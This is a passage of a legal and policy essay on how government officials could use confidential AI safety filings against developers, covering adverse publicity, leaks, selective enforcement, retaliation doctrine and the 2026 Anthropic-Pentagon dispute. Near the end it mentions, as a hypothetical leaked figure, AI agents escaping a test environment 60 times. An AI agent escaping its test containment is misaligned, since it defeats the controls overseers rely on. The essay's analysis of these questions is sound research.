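Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor, studied this kind of publicity in the early 1970s for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (Cortez 2011) recounts that some agencies at the time used adverse publicity as a main method of enforcement. Gellhorn worried that a press release can ruin a business before anyone has proved a violation. A company can contest a fine at a hearing before paying it, but customers who have left because of a press release may never learn that the agency was wrong.

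Official publicity can do damage even when officials have no bad motives. On 9 November 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the US health secretary announced that some cranberries from the Pacific Northwest contained a weedkiller that had caused cancer in rats. Shoppers across the country stopped buying cranberries. Inspectors cleared most of the crop and the government compensated growers, but only after the holiday.

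Gellhorn's work led to the Conference's Recommendation 73-1, which asked agencies to adopt clear standards for issuing statements that draw attention to agency action and may harm the people they identify. Nearly forty years later, Cortez found that most agencies still had no such standards, and that neither Congress nor the courts had imposed any. He wanted agencies to publish standards and courts to review publicity for abuse of discretion, while leaving officials wide freedom to speak. That freedom matters when an agency must quickly warn the public of a danger.

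Officials have more outlets now than they did in 1973 and are more eager to use them. The last two presidential administrations have aggressively used agency communications to pursue policy goals that may exceed the agencies' powers, according to Walters (2026).

A senior official who can lawfully issue a damaging statement has little need to leak. The statement carries more authority than an anonymous tip and brings less risk of prosecution. But everyone knows who made it, so the developer has someone to answer and perhaps to sue.

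### Fannie Mae and its regulator

The closest documented case of officials using a regulated company's confidential information to hurt it comes from mortgage finance. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted to accounting irregularities that its regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), had missed. Members of Congress began to question whether OFHEO, the predecessor of the housing agency that Bill Pulte now runs, was any use.

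OFHEO responded with a strategy of negative publicity about Freddie Mac and its larger rival Fannie Mae, according to a 2004 investigation by the US housing department's inspector general, described in Inman (2004). Stephen Blumenthal, OFHEO's deputy director, discussed with his staff how official announcements could hurt Fannie Mae's share price and help make the company submit.

On 24 February 2004 OFHEO wrote to Fannie Mae's chief executive, Franklin Raines, criticising the company's accounting. The examination was unfinished and staff opposed sending the letter, but OFHEO's leaders wanted it sent before Raines testified to Congress, so that he would face questions about it. These details come from *HUD IG Report Exposes OFHEO Attempt to Overstate Fannie Mae Problems* (2004), a press release from Senator Kit Bond's office that summarises testimony to the inspector general. OFHEO's public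 affairs consultant, Corinne Russell, testified that the director, Armando Falcon, had told her to give the letter to the Wall Street Journal. Falcon denied it. The agency's chief examiner called Falcon's insistence on the letter unethical and said that "press timing" seemed to be driving events.

Then on 31 March OFHEO announced that Fannie Mae might have to restate its earnings. A Senate committee was due to work on a bill about the two companies the next day. National Mortgage News reported that Bond complained the announcement looked like an attempt to influence the vote.

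The March announcement was official publicity. The February letter was a strategic leak if Russell's account is right, because the agency passed a confidential document to one newspaper without acknowledging it.

The evidence for the campaign's purpose is strong, because several people inside the agency described it to investigators. The alleged order to leak is less certain, because the only evidence is the conflicting accounts of Russell and Falcon. The inspector general concluded that Falcon had acted within his authority, and a US attorney declined to prosecute anyone over the "selective leak", according to National Mortgage News.

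Bond was not neutral either, since he had asked for the investigation himself. According to OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006), Fannie Mae's managers had told their lobbyists to get Congress to request such an investigation and to threaten OFHEO's budget until Falcon was replaced, though OFHEO had an obvious interest in making that claim.

Fannie Mae had broken the rules. FHFA (2023), OFHEO's successor, records a $6.3 billion restatement and a $400 million penalty. Raines, who lost his job, later argued in court that OFHEO officers had tried to depress the share price, and he demanded the documents behind the inspector general's findings, according to Accounting Today's *Former Fannie Mae CEO Charges Regulators with Depressing Stock Price*. Both sides may have been right, because officials can run a malicious publicity campaign about a genuine fraud. The fraud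 then makes it very hard to sympathise with the target.

The case shows officials planning to use a company's share price against it, but it only partly supports the argument about AI filings. OFHEO wanted to restore its reputation and bring a powerful company under control, and nothing in the testimony suggests that it acted because of something Fannie Mae had published.

The inspector general's office refused to release the report in October 2004, but Congress had lawfully received a copy, and in November the office of Representative Barney Frank briefly put it online.

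The evidence for a second episode involving Fannie Mae is thinner. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Emerging Details Illustrate Bush Administration Efforts to Rein in Fannie Mae* (2010) reports that documents released by a federal commission on the financial crisis indicate that the Bush administration leaked damaging information about the company to the press, and that its shares plunged. More recently, Fortune (2025) reported that Pulte requested confidential Fannie Mae data on large homebuilders while publicly hinting at a crackdown. A homebuilder might reasonably take the request and the hints together as a warning, although requesting data is not the same as leaking it.

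### The FDA's anonymous press call

On 5 March 2026 a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told reporters that an experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease was a "failed therapy". The agency had arranged the call, according to *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026), but the official spoke on condition of anonymity. The therapy belonged to uniQure, a small Dutch company that had complained publicly about the FDA's demand for another trial.

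Tirrell's *FDA goes on offense amid surge of criticism for recent drug decisions* reports that the official also attacked outside scientists and a retired FDA regulator who had criticised the agency. The press soon identified him as Vinay Prasad, who ran the division reviewing the therapy. According to BioSpace's *Prasad’s Request To Remain Anonymous Shines Light on FDA’s Transparency Problem*, he had accused uniQure of pushing "manipulated" data, although the FDA had previously said it generally could not provide confidential information about unapproved products.

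The call shares features with two rows of the table. The agency authorised it, as with official publicity, but the speaker withheld his name, as in a leak. David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, calls disclosures in this grey area "pleaks", a cross between plants and leaks.

UniQure's share price is a poor measure of the damage. Bloomberg Law's *UniQure Falls as FDA Seeks Controversial Gene Therapy Study* (2026) reported that the shares had already plunged on 2 March on news that the FDA wanted another trial. The day after the call, the FDA disclosed that Prasad would leave, and the shares were up 19% by late morning the following Monday, according to BioPharma Dive. Investors seem to have cared more about who would review the therapy than about how he had described it.

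A shareholder suit against uniQure was already under way when Hagens Berman (2026), a law firm seeking investors who had lost money, quoted the officials' accusation that the company had lied. Plaintiffs could use an AI developer's leaked risk summary in the same way.

There is very good evidence that Prasad publicly attacked a company under review, but the evidence that he meant to punish uniQure is mixed. He was answering critics, including the company, but he also had a legitimate reason to speak, because he thought uniQure had misdescribed the trial the agency wanted, and the company had discussed that trial with investors first. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) reported that the FDA softened its position after Prasad and the FDA commissioner had both left. In November the agency accepted the company's application for priority review,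 with a decision due by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

### Does the criminal law deter leakers?

Leaking is often a crime. A federal employee who discloses tax returns can get five years in prison, as Littlejohn did. The Trade Secrets Act, which covers confidential business information, sets a maximum prison sentence of one year and requires the employee's dismissal. Representative Jake Auchincloss accused Prasad of breaking that law, according to Stocktwits' *Biotech Stock QURE Once Tagged ‘Failed Product’*.

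State officials face weaker rules, and they will hold most of the AI filings. The Trade Secrets Act applies to federal employees, so it would cover a copy of a safety filing held in Washington but not the original held in Sacramento. California makes it a misdemeanour for an official to disclose confidential information for financial gain. An official who leaks to hurt a political enemy gains no money, so prosecutors would need another law, perhaps the one against stealing trade secrets. The EU's treaties forbid Commission staff to disclose business secrets, even after they leave.

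Prosecutors also seldom use the existing laws against leaking. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) tries to explain why American governments denounce leaks of classified information but do little about them. According to its abstract, reproduced on beSpacific, the United States had brought fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in its history up to then.

Leakers often go unpunished partly because they are hard to catch, but Pozen thinks that leaks also serve the government. Senior officials like to plant stories anonymously. If prosecutors went after every unauthorised leak, everyone would know that any leak they ignored was a plant, and plants would lose their value. Tolerating some unwelcome leaks keeps the public unsure which leaks are plants. Journalists and Congress also learn things from leaks that the government would never announce, which makes its secrecy easier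 to accept.

Sagar (2013), in a reply to Pozen, doubted that the tolerance of leaks was deliberate. He thought legal, technological and political obstacles had left presidents unable or unwilling to stop genuinely unauthorised leaks. The disagreement matters less to a developer than it might seem, because the leaker will probably escape on either account. The two theories do differ on what happens when a government badly wants to find a leaker, since Sagar would expect it to struggle even then.

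Prosecutors have brought more cases since 2013. One involved the confidential reports of suspicious transactions that banks must send the US Treasury, which closely resemble AI safety filings. Natalie Edwards, a Treasury official who regarded herself as a whistleblower, gave large numbers of these reports to BuzzFeed News, and in 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison. Like Littlejohn, she acted without her superiors' approval.

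People who share information with friends rather than reporters may be less likely to be prosecuted. The housing department's inspector general found that an official at Ginnie Mae, the government mortgage agency, had given a firm nonpublic information about another company. The inspector general referred the matter to the Justice Department, which did not prosecute. Prosecutors had also declined to pursue the alleged OFHEO leak. These cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly because tax law is unusually strict, but they suggest that criminal law deters junior employees more than agency heads. An agency head can often authorise the release, which makes it legal.

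One California rule might discourage selective release. An agency that discloses an exempt public record to one outsider generally can't keep withholding it from others who ask. If that rule applied to safety filings, an official who gave a reporter the most damaging paragraph of Alder's filing might have to release the rest, including the 500,000 test runs. But SB 53 exempts these filings from the entire public records act, so a court could decide that the rule doesn't apply to them.

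### Burning the source

The other objection is that publicity harms the office's own interests. A developer whose summary appears in the newspaper will write a blander one next quarter, and the office will know less about the most dangerous models. OFHEO's examiners, who had to keep examining Fannie Mae, were the ones who resisted the letter.

This harm is serious, but the leaker may not suffer it. Suppose a leak would make a developer's quarterly summaries useless for the next four years. An official who plans to stay that long would lose 16 summaries, while one who leaves next month would lose none. An elected official who wants a headline before the November election may never have planned to read them. The leak mainly harms the staff who use the files and whoever holds the job next.

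How much an agency risks by leaking also depends on whether the developer can stop sharing information with it. The federal testing scheme is voluntary, so a company that suffered a leak could refuse to hand over its next model. That gives federal officials a good reason to keep its secrets, unless they can penalize refusal in some other way. In California a developer has to keep filing, but it controls how much detail to include. The European Commission can demand documents and fine a company for withholding them, so it risks less if one of its officials leaks.

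Officials who only threaten to leak avoid most of this harm, because the developer keeps its secret and other companies never hear about the threat. But the threatened developer will be careful about what it writes down next time.

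## What courts can and cannot stop

Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, have filed nearly identical reports 12 days late. California's Attorney General sues Alder, whose chief executive has called the Attorney General incompetent in speeches, but not the friendlier Birch. Alder wants a judge to stop the case or order someone to pay damages for bringing it.

Alder's lawyers could argue that the state treated Alder worse than Birch, that the state had no right to spare Birch, or that the state sued Alder because of the chief executive's speeches. The last argument is the most promising, but all three are harder to make because Alder's report was late.

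### Proving unequal treatment

The US Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws, so officials may not choose whom to prosecute based on race, religion or the exercise of a right such as free speech. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), Chinese laundry owners won their case after San Francisco officials refused 200 Chinese applicants permission to run laundries in wooden buildings but approved 80 non-Chinese applicants under similar conditions. The Supreme Court cited the case in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) as evidence that such claims can be proved, but few later claimants have had comparable numbers.

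A claimant has to show that officials spared similar violators and did so for a forbidden reason. David Wayte tried to show this in the 1980s, after he refused to register for the military draft and wrote to officials to tell them so. Hundreds of thousands of men had failed to register, but the government was prosecuting only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. Wayte argued that this policy singled out protesters.

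In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against Wayte because he had not shown that officials chose the policy because it would fall mainly on protesters, though they may have known that it would. The justices also noted that self-reports spared the government a search for violators, and that a letter announcing a refusal to register for the draft was strong evidence of intent. An attorney general could defend a policy of suing developers over what they admit in their own filings in much the same way, even if the most candid developers suffered most.

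To prove its claim, Alder would want the state's files on Birch, but *Armstrong* makes them hard to get. The defendants in that case were black and faced federal charges of dealing crack cocaine. They asked for the prosecutors' records and offered a list of 24 similar cases from one year, all with black defendants. The Supreme Court refused because the list did not identify anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. In 2002 the Court restated the rule that a defendant needs some evidence of both unequal treatment and intent to discriminate before the government has to open its files.

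The justices thought that the *Armstrong* defendants could have found suitable comparisons in state court records. Alder cannot do the same because Birch's report is confidential. Alder would need some evidence about Birch before it could obtain more, and it would have that only if a whistleblower came forward or Birch said publicly that it had been late. The Court left open whether a defendant needs such a comparison when prosecutors admit to a discriminatory purpose.

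*Armstrong* was a criminal case, and a company can usually demand documents more easily when the state sues it in civil court. But judges have applied similar standards to civil enforcement. After a New York church bought newspaper advertisements urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton in 1992, the IRS revoked its tax exemption. The church said the agency had ignored churches that helped other candidates. It won access to some of the agency's records but still lost in *Branch Ministries v. Rossotti* (2000), because none of the other churches had run that kind of national advertisement. California could probably also find some difference between Alder and Birch to justify treating them differently.

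A company can also claim that officials singled it out even if it doesn't belong to any wider group. Grace Olech asked her Illinois village to connect her home to the water supply. In return, the village demanded the use of a 33-foot strip of her land, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. She blamed ill will over an earlier lawsuit she had won. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one" because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners without a rational basis.

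Olech could point to a standard of 15 feet, but enforcement decisions rarely have such a clear standard. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), the Court used the example of a police officer on a busy road who can stop only some of the speeding drivers. A driver who gets a ticket can't complain merely that others escaped, because the officer's job requires such choices. A court would give Alder the same answer if the Attorney General's office had two late reports and only one free lawyer.

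### Why courts leave favours alone

Alder might do better to challenge the decision to spare Birch, but courts almost never review such decisions. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the 1985 case that lists the factors an agency may weigh, death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a federal agency's refusal to enforce the law.

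A claimant can overcome the *Heckler* presumption if a statute specifies when the agency must act. The Court also left room for a challenge to an agency that abandons its duties altogether. Neither exception covers an isolated favour to one company. *Heckler* applies to federal agencies, but California judges are also very reluctant to order a prosecutor to bring a case.

Alder would have trouble even getting a court to hear the case. In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a mother wanted Texas to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support. The Supreme Court said a private person has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. It relied on the same principle in 2023, when it ruled that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

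These rules make sense because judges are badly placed to decide how an office should spend its time. But they also let an official reward friends without ever bringing a false case, by suing only over real violations and ignoring those committed by allies. A judge can find every lawsuit sound, but nobody can make the official explain why other violators weren't sued.

### Retaliation, step by step

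A retaliation claim lets Alder talk about the official's motive without first finding a company that officials spared. As the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) sets out the test, Alder would have to show that:

1. it engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects;
2. the official then did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness, in Alder's position, from speaking again;
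3. the speech caused the official to act.

Calling an elected official incompetent is clearly protected. The second step is harder for a rich company than for a small one, because the state could argue that a $1 million fine would not silence a company worth $500 billion. Alder would answer that the lawsuit also frightens customers and investors, but it would need evidence. Twitter sued Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton over a demand for documents that followed its ban on Donald Trump. It lost in 2022 because its account of how the demand had chilled its speech was too vague, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025).

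Officials seldom write down a bad motive, so judges accept indirect evidence of the third step, such as hostile remarks, suspicious timing or the lack of any other explanation.

If Alder gets this far, the state can still win by showing that it would have sued anyway. This defence comes from *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had declined to renew the contract of a teacher who had called a radio station about a new staff dress code and had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court did not want him to keep his job merely because he had spoken to the press, so it allowed the board to show that it would have let him go even if he had not called the station.

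The official has to show what would have happened, not just what the law allowed. Judge Rita Lin applied that distinction in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in which the government failed to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway. She contrasted the case with a 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In that case, hostile remarks in a set of talking points did not defeat an executive order because the judges thought the president would have issued it anyway.

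### When the violation is real

The test is much harder to pass if the official had good grounds to act. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the head of a company that made mail-sorting equipment had lobbied against the Postal Service's plans. Postal inspectors investigated him, and prosecutors brought criminal charges that a judge threw out for lack of evidence. When he sued the inspectors for retaliation, the Supreme Court required him to prove that the charges lacked probable cause. Probable cause is a reasonable basis, well short of proof, for thinking that someone broke the law.

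The Court reasoned that an inspector may bear a grudge, but a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. The Supreme Court noted in *Nieves v. Bartlett* that prosecutors are generally immune from suit and that judges presume they acted properly. If the charges had a sound basis, the prosecutor would probably have brought them whatever the inspector felt. Similarly, in California, a hostile official at the Office of Emergency Services could pass on Alder's report to an Attorney General who had no grudge.

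*Nieves* (2019) extended the rule to arrests, with an exception for offences that officers usually ignore. In the Court's example, a critic of the police who is arrested for jaywalking can still sue with objective evidence that officers don't arrest other jaywalkers. The legal scholar Amy Moore called this exception "almost impossible to prove" in *Plausible Retaliation*.

The Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) made it somewhat easier to sue over a retaliatory arrest. Sylvia Gonzalez, a new member of a Texas town council, had organised a petition to remove the city manager. After a council meeting, the mayor asked her to check her binder, and she found the petition there. She later spent an evening in jail, accused of taking a government record. She conceded that there was probable cause, but she had searched ten years of local records and found that nobody had been charged under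 the same law for trying to steal a document of this kind. The 215 felony indictments she found mostly involved things like fake identity papers. A lower court wanted her to name people who had mishandled a petition in the same way without being arrested. The justices said this demanded too much and sent the case back.

Lawyers disagree about how broad the exception now is. Bidwell and Jaicomo (2024), who represented Gonzalez, say that any objective evidence is enough if it makes it more likely that officers have let similar conduct pass. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, insisted that the exception remains narrow and that evidence of an official's hostility does not count towards it.

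An AI developer would prove little by searching enforcement records as Gonzalez did. The Supreme Court gave weight to her results especially because the law was old and her kind of conduct was not new. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers a handful of large companies. If no other company has been sued over a late report, that may be because no other company has filed late.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether probable cause defeats a retaliation claim about a civil lawsuit, which is all that SB 53 allows. *Gonzalez* left open whether the rule covers even arrests that officials plan in advance. Lower courts have often extended it. The Eleventh Circuit applied it to a civil suit that a Florida town had filed, although Nahmod Law (2020) notes that one judge objected to the suggestion that the rule had no exceptions in such cases. In *Berry Meadows v. James Enyeart* (2015),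 a man accused local officials of pursuing him out of spite. The Sixth Circuit concluded that they would have acted anyway, because they had probable cause to believe that he had violated rules on septic systems.

New York's courts have taken the same view in a similar case. Letitia James, whose office will enforce the RAISE Act, called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for attorney general in 2018, and promised to investigate it. In 2020 she sued it over its leaders' spending. The NRA replied that she was punishing it for its opinions. Axios' *New York judge dismisses NRA's claim of "witch hunt" investigation* (2022) reports that the trial judge thought the evidence James had found undermined any suggestion of a pretext. The New York Appellate Digest's *The National Rifle Association's (NRA's) First Amendment Retaliation and Selective Enforcement Counterclaims* (2023) reports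 that an appeals court also rejected the NRA's claim in 2023, because James had probable cause to sue. The NRA had also failed to show that she treated it differently from others, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Court Affirms Dismissal of NRA Claims Of Retaliation, Selective Enforcement*. A jury later found that the NRA's leaders had misspent its money.

James may have had no improper motive. The outcome matters to developers because the NRA's claim failed once she had a sound case, even though her campaign remarks were about as hostile as such remarks get.

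James had to investigate to get her evidence, but a developer's safety filing can give an official the same defence from the start. It is a dated statement in which the developer may admit the fact that makes a lawsuit reasonable. An official who dislikes a developer can read its filings until a real reason to sue turns up. The law that requires candour therefore weakens the developer's best protection against an official who abuses that law.

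### Alder's evidence in front of a judge

Alder's prospects depend heavily on which test the judge applies. The table lists some evidence Alder might have and assumes that Alito is right about the exception in *Nieves*.

| Alder's evidence | If probable cause normally defeats the claim | If the state must show it would have sued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Angry public remarks by the Attorney General | Does not count towards the exception | Suggests a motive |
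| An internal email: "Sue Alder, they insulted us" | Does not count towards the exception | Very strong |
| An internal email: "We never sue over late reports" | Counts, because it describes the office's practice | Very strong |
| Birch's identical report, which led to no lawsuit | Counts, and may be the best evidence available | Strong, unless the state can explain the difference |

At first, Alder would probably have only the angry remarks as evidence, so under the stricter test its claim would end before it saw either email or Birch's file. Under the ordinary test, Alder could demand documents, and a judge could let its lawyers read Birch's report if they kept it secret. The state would then have to explain why it had spared Birch. It might have a good answer, such as that Birch volunteered its internal messages.

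A real violation does not justify every demand that the government makes in a lawsuit. If the Attorney General sued over one late report but demanded every message between Alder's staff and journalists, the late report would explain the lawsuit but not the demand. Alder might then persuade the judge to narrow the demand, even if it could not stop the lawsuit.

Winning might not bring Alder any money. The Attorney General would be immune from damages for the decision to sue. Investigators have only qualified immunity, but that protected Maria Vullo in the NRA's other case. The Fifth Circuit (2025) also granted it to officials in a suit over an arrest that predated *Nieves*, even though the Supreme Court had since corrected the Fifth Circuit's reading of the law. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled out damages against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation.

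Alder would mostly be asking a judge to halt the case, but federal judges usually stay out of a state's enforcement suit once it has begun, unless the state is acting in bad faith. If the federal court stayed out, Alder would have to raise retaliation as a defence in a California court while the suit and the news coverage continued.

### Media Matters against Texas and the FTC

Courts can act faster against an investigation that has not yet become a lawsuit. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that ads on the social network X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear" lawsuit. Within days X sued Media Matters, and Paxton opened an investigation of the group under a Texas consumer law and demanded many of its internal records.

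Media Matters sued Paxton in Washington, where a judge blocked his demand in April 2024 and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order on 30 May 2025. The group had detailed evidence of harm. Editors had turned down two of a reporter's articles, and other organisations had limited their work with the group. Paxton's press release tied the investigation to the group's published article, and he did not dispute on appeal that he was retaliating. In an earlier case about ExxonMobil, he had argued that attorneys general could abuse such demands to silence people. Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result but thought that most of the self-censorship was the group's own choice, and that only the damage to its relationships gave it a right to sue.

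The judge who blocked Paxton's demand also blocked a similar one from Missouri's attorney general, who later dropped his appeal and investigation, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

The FTC then sent Media Matters its own 16-page demand on 20 May 2025, seeking financial records, communications with other groups and details of how Media Matters evaluated news sources. By law the FTC has to say which violation it is investigating, but it did not do so in this demand. A judge blocked the demand 87 days later.

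In October 2025 the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend that order. The majority relied on the breadth of the demand, the lack of an explanation and the two years of official action against Media Matters. It also cited promises by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left". Finally, it cited insults that three of his senior staff had directed at the group before he hired them.

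The same judges warned that Media Matters still faced "daunting legal hurdles". The FTC had sent similar demands to 16 other organisations and might yet show that it would have sent this one anyway. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, considered the investigation an ordinary antitrust inquiry. He pointed out that no decision-maker at the FTC had mentioned Media Matters before it began. He also noted that Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, had named Facebook as a target many times before she took office and later pursued it.

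No court settled the disagreement. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other groups in April 2026, after settling related claims against advertisers. Media Matters (2026) says instead that the FTC wanted to avoid losing its appeal. It also says the agency signed a binding agreement never to issue a similar demand to it.

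Days before the group announced that agreement, the Supreme Court ruled on a New Jersey subpoena for the names of a religious charity's donors. Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* explains that the subpoena harmed the charity as soon as officials issued it, because it would frighten donors away. Targets of such demands can therefore go to federal court early, though they may still lose. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* stresses that the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid.

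These cases show that a determined target can stop a retaliatory investigation within months. But Media Matters had two advantages that Alder lacks. The officials it faced, or people close to them, had talked openly about their dislike of the group or of its politics. And the FTC's original demand identified no violation, whereas California's Attorney General could cite the section of SB 53, the date and Alder's own report. Courts would find it much harder to stop an official who kept quiet about such motives and had a real violation on file.

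### After a leak

Suppose that, instead of a lawsuit, Alder faces a newspaper story about the 60 times its agents escaped from a test environment. The story came from Alder's confidential filing and leaves out the 500,000 test runs.

Companies can sometimes go to court before an agency releases their information. In the 1970s Chrysler tried to stop a federal agency from disclosing reports about its hiring of women and minorities. *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) held that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the Trade Secrets Act gave the company a right to sue, but that it could ask a judge to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. California courts allow a similar suit against state bodies. But a leak to a reporter gives Alder no warning and no official decision to challenge, and a court can't make a published number secret again.

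*Paul v. Davis* (1976) limits claims for lost reputation. Police in Kentucky had sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included Edward Davis, and a court soon dismissed the charge against him. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation violates the constitutional right to due process only if the victim also loses something more, such as a legal right or status. The Northern District found that Anthropic met this kind of requirement, but officials in that case had combined public accusations with a ban on business. Alder has lost only customers and some of its share price.

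The developer could claim that the leak was retaliation, but judges are cautious about such claims when officials have acted only through speech. In *Mulligan v. Nichols* (2016), the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by a banker who said Los Angeles police officers had helped spread damaging material about him after he accused them of beating him. A libel claim would also fail, because the figure of 60 escapes is true.

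Trade secrets have better protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said the government might owe compensation if it disclosed pesticide data it had promised to keep secret. A description of Alder's safeguards could qualify as a trade secret, but an embarrassing count of failures probably would not. The state could also argue that the leaker had acted without authority.

Congress has given victims the right to sue the government over the disclosure of their tax returns, and the IRS paid the National Organization for Marriage $50,000 after an IRS clerk mistakenly released the group's donor list. SB 53 contains no comparable remedy.

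Most other claims depend on finding out who leaked, but federal courts give reporters a limited privilege to protect their sources. In *Zerilli v. Smith* (1981), which the D.C. Circuit still follows, two men believed that Justice Department staff had given a Detroit newspaper transcripts of their wiretapped conversations. The court would not make the reporter name the source, because the men had not first questioned the officials who might have leaked them.

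Courts sometimes override a reporter's privilege to protect sources. The scientist Yanping Chen sued the government after material from an FBI investigation of her was leaked to Fox News. After she questioned many officials without finding the source, a judge held the reporter Catherine Herridge in contempt for refusing to name the person, and the appeals court upheld that decision in September 2025. Chen relied on the federal Privacy Act, which protects individuals but not companies. California also shields reporters more strongly than federal law does. Alder could spend years questioning staff at the Office of Emergency Services and still not know whom to sue.

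### Challenging the European Commission

A developer in Europe would have stronger written rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Commission to handle people's affairs impartially and fairly, and to hear them before deciding against them. Before the Commission fines a provider under the AI Act, the provider can see the evidence and respond to it. It can then appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The courts can also annul a decision if the Commission used its powers for an improper purpose, although companies rarely prove this.

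Even so, the comparison with Birch would be of limited use to Alder. Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law, but the courts have long held that nobody can rely on an unlawful favour that officials granted to someone else. If the Commission wrongly spared Birch, Alder would still owe its fine.

Breach of the duty of confidentiality has led to at least one notable award of damages. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Roche, told the European Commission about the company's anticompetitive practices. The Commission later gave Roche documents that helped it identify him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. There was never any doubt that the Commission was the source of the disclosure, and in 1985 the European Court of Justice ordered it to compensate Adams for half of his losses, because he had also been careless.

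A leak is less likely to help a company in court if the company has broken the rules. In 1998 the press reported a large fine against Volkswagen before the Commission had formally adopted it. The EU's lower court agreed in 2000 that the leak had breached the duty of secrecy. But it refused to annul the decision on that ground, because Volkswagen had not shown that the Commission would have decided differently without the leak.

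## What has happened to AI developers so far

Federal officials used their powers against Anthropic twice in the first half of 2026, threatening its business each time. The company had been arguing publicly with the government before both actions. Officials do not appear to have used a confidential safety filing in either case.

The table shows, for each of four episodes, whether officials pressured a developer, whether the pressure followed criticism, and whether officials used confidential safety information.

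| Episode | Pressure | Followed criticism? | Confidential safety information used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Severe | Yes, by one day | No sign of it |
| The export-control order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Severe but brief | Yes, but the link is uncertain | Reportedly a warning from another company, not a filing |
| Federal review of new models, since August 2026 | None documented | No known link | Unknown, because the rules are secret |
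| California's lawsuit against OpenAI, November 2026 | A lawsuit | No known link | No filing, but the state cited a figure that OpenAI had given investigators |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

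In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told the department in private emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He made similar arguments publicly in a long essay in January 2026 and a New York Times interview in February.

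Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's contractors and every other agency. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threat to designate it a supply-chain risk treated it as a danger.

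Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

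OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a staff memo that later leaked to the press, Amodei claimed that the government disfavoured Anthropic because it supported AI regulation and had not supported Trump. He was not a neutral judge of the government's motives, but the sequence resembles the fourth premise of the argument about filings, in which officials punish a critic and reward a company that cooperates with them.

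More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Even a $2 billion loss would be 500 times the $4 million maximum fine that the hypothetical developer faced in California for four violations of SB 53.

### Four pages of reasons

Hegseth relied on a law that lets him exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 because it was worried about attacks on the department's computer systems. The department's rules say that its under secretary for intelligence must assess the risk first. Instead, the assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. His four-page memo was dated 2 March, the first working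 day after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment.

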